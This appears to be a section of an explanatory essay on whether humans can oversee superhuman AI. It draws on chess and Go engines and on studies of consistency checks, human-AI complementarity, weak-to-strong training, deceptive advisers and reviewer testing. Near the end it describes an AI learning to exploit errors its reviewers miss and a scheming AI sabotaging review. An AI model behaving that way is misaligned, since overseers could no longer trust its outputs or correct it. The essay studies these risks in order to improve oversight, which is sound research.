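People can find some errors in a superhuman system without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from rules that even a novice can verify. For example, an engine should give equivalent positions the same evaluation. When it doesn't, at least one of the evaluations is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

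They tested Leela with four rules. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation, and neither should swapping the two sides' roles. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should leave the evaluation the same. Playing the move that the engine recommends should also leave it the same, apart from tiny differences. Leela examined 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table converts its evaluations to expected scores, so a difference of 25 points is half the distance between a draw and a win.

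| Rule | Positions tested | Differ by more than 5 points | Differ by more than 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but at 0% after the move it recommended, a blunder that let White threaten mate. Stockfish also failed all the checks in some positions. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 7. When a program searched for boards with contradictory evaluations instead of generating boards at random, the share with evaluations that differed by more than 25 points rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

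This is good evidence that people can help detect errors, but they supply the rule and a program does the checking. Similarly, in the Go evidence, people chose what to search for and a program found KataGo's weakness.

Passing the checks proves little, as Fluri and colleagues stress. An engine that evaluates Penrose's fortress as winning for Black can give the same wrong evaluation before and after every move, and also when the sides are swapped. Training a system to pass one check may not help it pass others. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities that an event would and would not happen, the two added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But its forecasts for reworded versions of the same question then differed by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. GPT-4 is far behind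 today's models, but a current system could have the same problem.

### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

Three recent studies tested complementarity on tasks closer to real oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker searched the web and ran 50 times on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

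The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and a majority vote of raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the raters' verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the web evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusion, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, with 29% fewer errors than the AI alone.

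This is complementarity, even though the AI was clearly better than the people overall. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly overstated, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The method works only if the AI's confidence is lower where it makes mistakes. KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% while it was losing its circular groups, so the same rule would never have brought in a person.

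Combining people's answers with an AI's produced almost no gain across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested paid members of the public and GPT-5-mini on general knowledge, long texts, reasoning and detecting deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The best combination was right on about four more of the 952 test questions than the AI alone, which could easily be chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether its answer was right.

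The largest of the three studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive answers and biased judgements. It used 416 raters, whose votes the researchers combined in groups of three. The methods for combining the raters' answers with the AI's brought no gain on average, even though the raters and the AI were about equally accurate, which should make teamwork easier.

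| Study | People (majority vote) | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% if people see the evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | on average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

The last row is an average over 260 combinations of task, AI model and method. If anything, it is too favourable, because it uses whichever selection rule did best on the test questions in each case.

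Shi and colleagues still see a large opportunity, because the people were right and the AI model Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore be right 78.0% of the time. That figure has the same flaw as the oracle in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams. If every question had two possible answers and a coin flip replaced the human vote, someone who always knew whether to follow Claude or the coin would still be right 83% of the time.

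People's disagreement with the AI is a useful warning that it may be wrong, but not a good reason to overrule it. When the two disagreed, the AI was wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 35% overall. But the AI was right and the people wrong on 15.5% of the items, and always siding with the people would lower accuracy by 2.8 points.

People also added more variety than a second AI model did. On the held-out items, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. This supports step 3 of the argument better than the evidence from chess, where a model of human play can often replace the person. But the study compared people with only one alternative, and a program trained to predict the raters' answers might do better.

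All three studies recruited members of the public online, so they don't measure what experts would add. Xu and colleagues expect that experts could produce quite different results, especially on questions that require specialist knowledge.

### Showing reviewers the AI's answer

Showing reviewers the AI's answers seems like a natural way to help them. In Shi and colleagues' study, one group of raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The table shows how often the group votes were right.

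| | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items the AI got right | 76% | 84% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the votes became much less useful for catching the AI's errors. The share of items on which people could have corrected the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On one set of unsafe plans for AI agents, the share that raters judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The groups were not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed.

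When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one on a set of deception tasks, and 16% did on a set about people's values. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer the AI preferred, but perhaps its arguments for that answer were more convincing.

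Splitting a task into parts can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide each item into smaller questions for people to answer. For one conversation, raters had to decide whether an AI was behaving deceptively, but the assisting AI asked them only about the gardening advice and never about deception. This kind of help did not improve performance on any of the three deception tasks.

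In Jain and colleagues' study, the help given to raters worked because it included only search results and quoted evidence. On the sentences where the AI had low confidence, this help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

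Even the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence now made them less accurate. Chess players who analyse with the engine switched on may have the same problem.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

People also oversee AI systems by supplying the examples and ratings that developers use in training. If the system is better than its teachers, it might learn their mistakes. An OpenAI team, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a small model in place of the human teacher. The small model labelled the data, and a larger model trained on its labels. They measured success as

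gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did no harm. One task was to find the first move of a Lichess puzzle. With the weakest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap on this task. The share recovered could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size, but it fell as the student grew. Training two models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, improved the results. On language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over half.

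Later work has done much better on chess puzzles. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is right. The student then trains only on the answers the network rates most likely to be right. The table shows how many puzzles the largest student in each of two model families solved.

| | Qwen3 | OLMo2 |
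|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student, random selection of the teacher's answers | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student, trusted answers only | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student, correct answers | 39.9% | 54.5% |

By OpenAI's formula, filtering raised the gap recovered from 95% to 113% for Qwen3 and from 38% to 50% for OLMo2. Qwen3's 95% without filtering is surprising, because its teacher was usually wrong. The untrained models had solved no puzzles in this test, so the training may mainly have taught them how to give an answer, using chess knowledge they already had.

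Choosing suitable puzzles also seems to matter more than correcting the labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the Qwen3 student's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

A weak supervisor can be useful for oversight if someone knows where it is reliable. About 95% of the trusted answers were correct, although the teacher solved only 6.9% of all puzzles. But the network learned whom to trust from puzzles with known solutions, and it did not transfer well to different kinds of task. People may also be easier to imitate than a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems will probably represent human behaviour well and so could learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true.

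### Advice from people who may be lying

None of these studies tested what happens when the stronger party wants the weaker one to fail. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes an informal experiment that did. Alex, a player of roughly 800 to 900 strength on the US rating scale, played a bot that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Zane and two other advisers, all of about 1500 to 1600 strength, discussed each move with Alex. Zane was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose.

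Alex won but thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for most of the game to build trust, but the bot's position collapsed before he could exploit it. When Zane recommended a queen move on move 21, the liar made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct. On move 30, Alex rejected a simple winning line that Zane suggested because it looked like a trick.

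Alex concentrated on judging the suggested moves and did not try to identify the liars. He found it much easier to judge a move than to think of one, and felt that he was playing better than usual. This strategy is reasonable if the weaker player can recognise a bad move when someone points it out, but that may not be possible when the gap in skill is larger. Alex's distrust also led him to turn down good advice.

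One game is very weak evidence, and Zane organised only two. There was no comparison game without advisers, so it isn't clear that the advice helped at all. A better experiment would give many players single positions with a choice of two moves, and randomly assign them an honest adviser, a mixed group of advisers or no advice. If players choose the better move 60% of the time alone and 70% with a mixed group, about 350 decisions in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An engine could identify the better move, so the experiment would be cheap.

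### Judging research proposals

Some oversight tasks have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs they felt strongly about. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with their choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Guessing on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

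TASTE's score measures agreement with experts, which gives other experts an advantage, and it does not show that the proposals they prefer lead to better research. This weakens what at first looks like the best evidence that experts still add something. A commenter on the forum post about TASTE also calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and thought that the model had too few resources to give a considered opinion.

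Baig and colleagues built the test to measure progress towards automating safety research, and agreement with experts is a sensible start for that. To find out whether the experts' judgements are right, someone would have to carry out both proposals in several pairs and have other researchers rate the results without knowing which proposal the experts had preferred.

### Where games and oversight differ

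Engines could become so strong at games because games have fixed rules and checkable results, which let an engine play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Where results are harder to check, AI systems may have less of a lead, which leaves people more to add than in chess. But it is also harder to find out whether the people are right. A chess player who keeps overruling the engine soon loses games, while a reviewer of AI-written reports may never learn which objections were mistaken.

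Stockfish's errors come from the limits of its search and its network, and it doesn't adapt them to the person watching. But an AI system that learns from reviewers' approval may come to produce whatever they approve, including errors they tend to miss. The attack on KataGo shows how much damage a program can do by training against an opponent's weakness, and in oversight the weakness may be the reviewer's. It is also discouraging that people in the cheating survey recognised concealed engine help only 54% of the time.

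The evidence from games probably overstates how much human reviewers can contribute, but that doesn't make AI reviewers a safe replacement. Jain and colleagues point out that an AI capable of scheming could also sabotage the reviewing, and that societies have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI.

People have a clearer advantage when a task has no agreed score. Nobody knows a patient's preferences better than the patient, and Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate about human preferences. But this applies only to the people whose preferences are at stake. A paid reviewer has to guess them, and a model trained on many people's choices might guess better, just as Maia-3 predicts human chess moves. People's preferences also change, though, so a model trained on past choices may be a poor guide in a new situation.

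### Testing a reviewer before relying on the review

The evidence from these games doesn't justify assuming that a human check makes a superhuman system safer, but it does suggest a way to test this. An organisation can collect outputs with known answers, have the reviewer judge them before seeing the AI's verdict, and count how many errors the reviewer would correct and how many correct outputs the reviewer would spoil.

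A human reviewer can do harm or be very useful, depending on what happens after they object to an output. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer objects to 20 of those errors but also to 5% of the correct outputs, or about 48. If the reviewer has the final say, the number of errors rises from 50 to 78. If each objection instead leads to a second check that always finds the right answer, 68 checks reduce the errors to 30. Checking 68 outputs at random would find only three or four errors.

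Measuring how many errors a reviewer notices takes a lot of data if errors are rare. Estimating a 40% detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 errors, or about 1,800 outputs if 5% of them are wrong. Planting known errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to notice than the system's own, especially if the system has learned what reviewers miss.

The comparison should include cheaper alternatives, such as a second AI model, consistency checks, or a program trained to predict the reviewer's verdicts. If the program catches the same errors as the reviewer, the organisation needs people mainly to keep the program up to date.

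The results also need to be reported separately for each kind of task. In Shi and colleagues' study, showing people the AI's candidate answers raised their accuracy by over 30 points on a test of bias and lowered it by 26 points on a test of factual accuracy, and an average would hide both effects. Ferrario and colleagues add that a team's overall gain can hide failures for particular groups of people, and that little is known about how stable such gains are when the AI changes or the people learn. Organisations should repeat the test regularly, because raters can outgrow the AI's help, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study.

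All of this depends on known answers, which will be missing for the tasks where an AI system is furthest ahead. One way around this is sandwiching, in which less skilled people supervise a system and a more reliable judge, who takes no part in the supervision, checks the outcome. Chess suits this approach well because a club player could review a much stronger program's moves and replace any that look wrong, and Stockfish could then judge which move was better. About 190 replacements would be enough to distinguish a player who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Researchers could repeat the test with increasingly strong programs to find how large the skill gap can get before the player's corrections do more harm than good.
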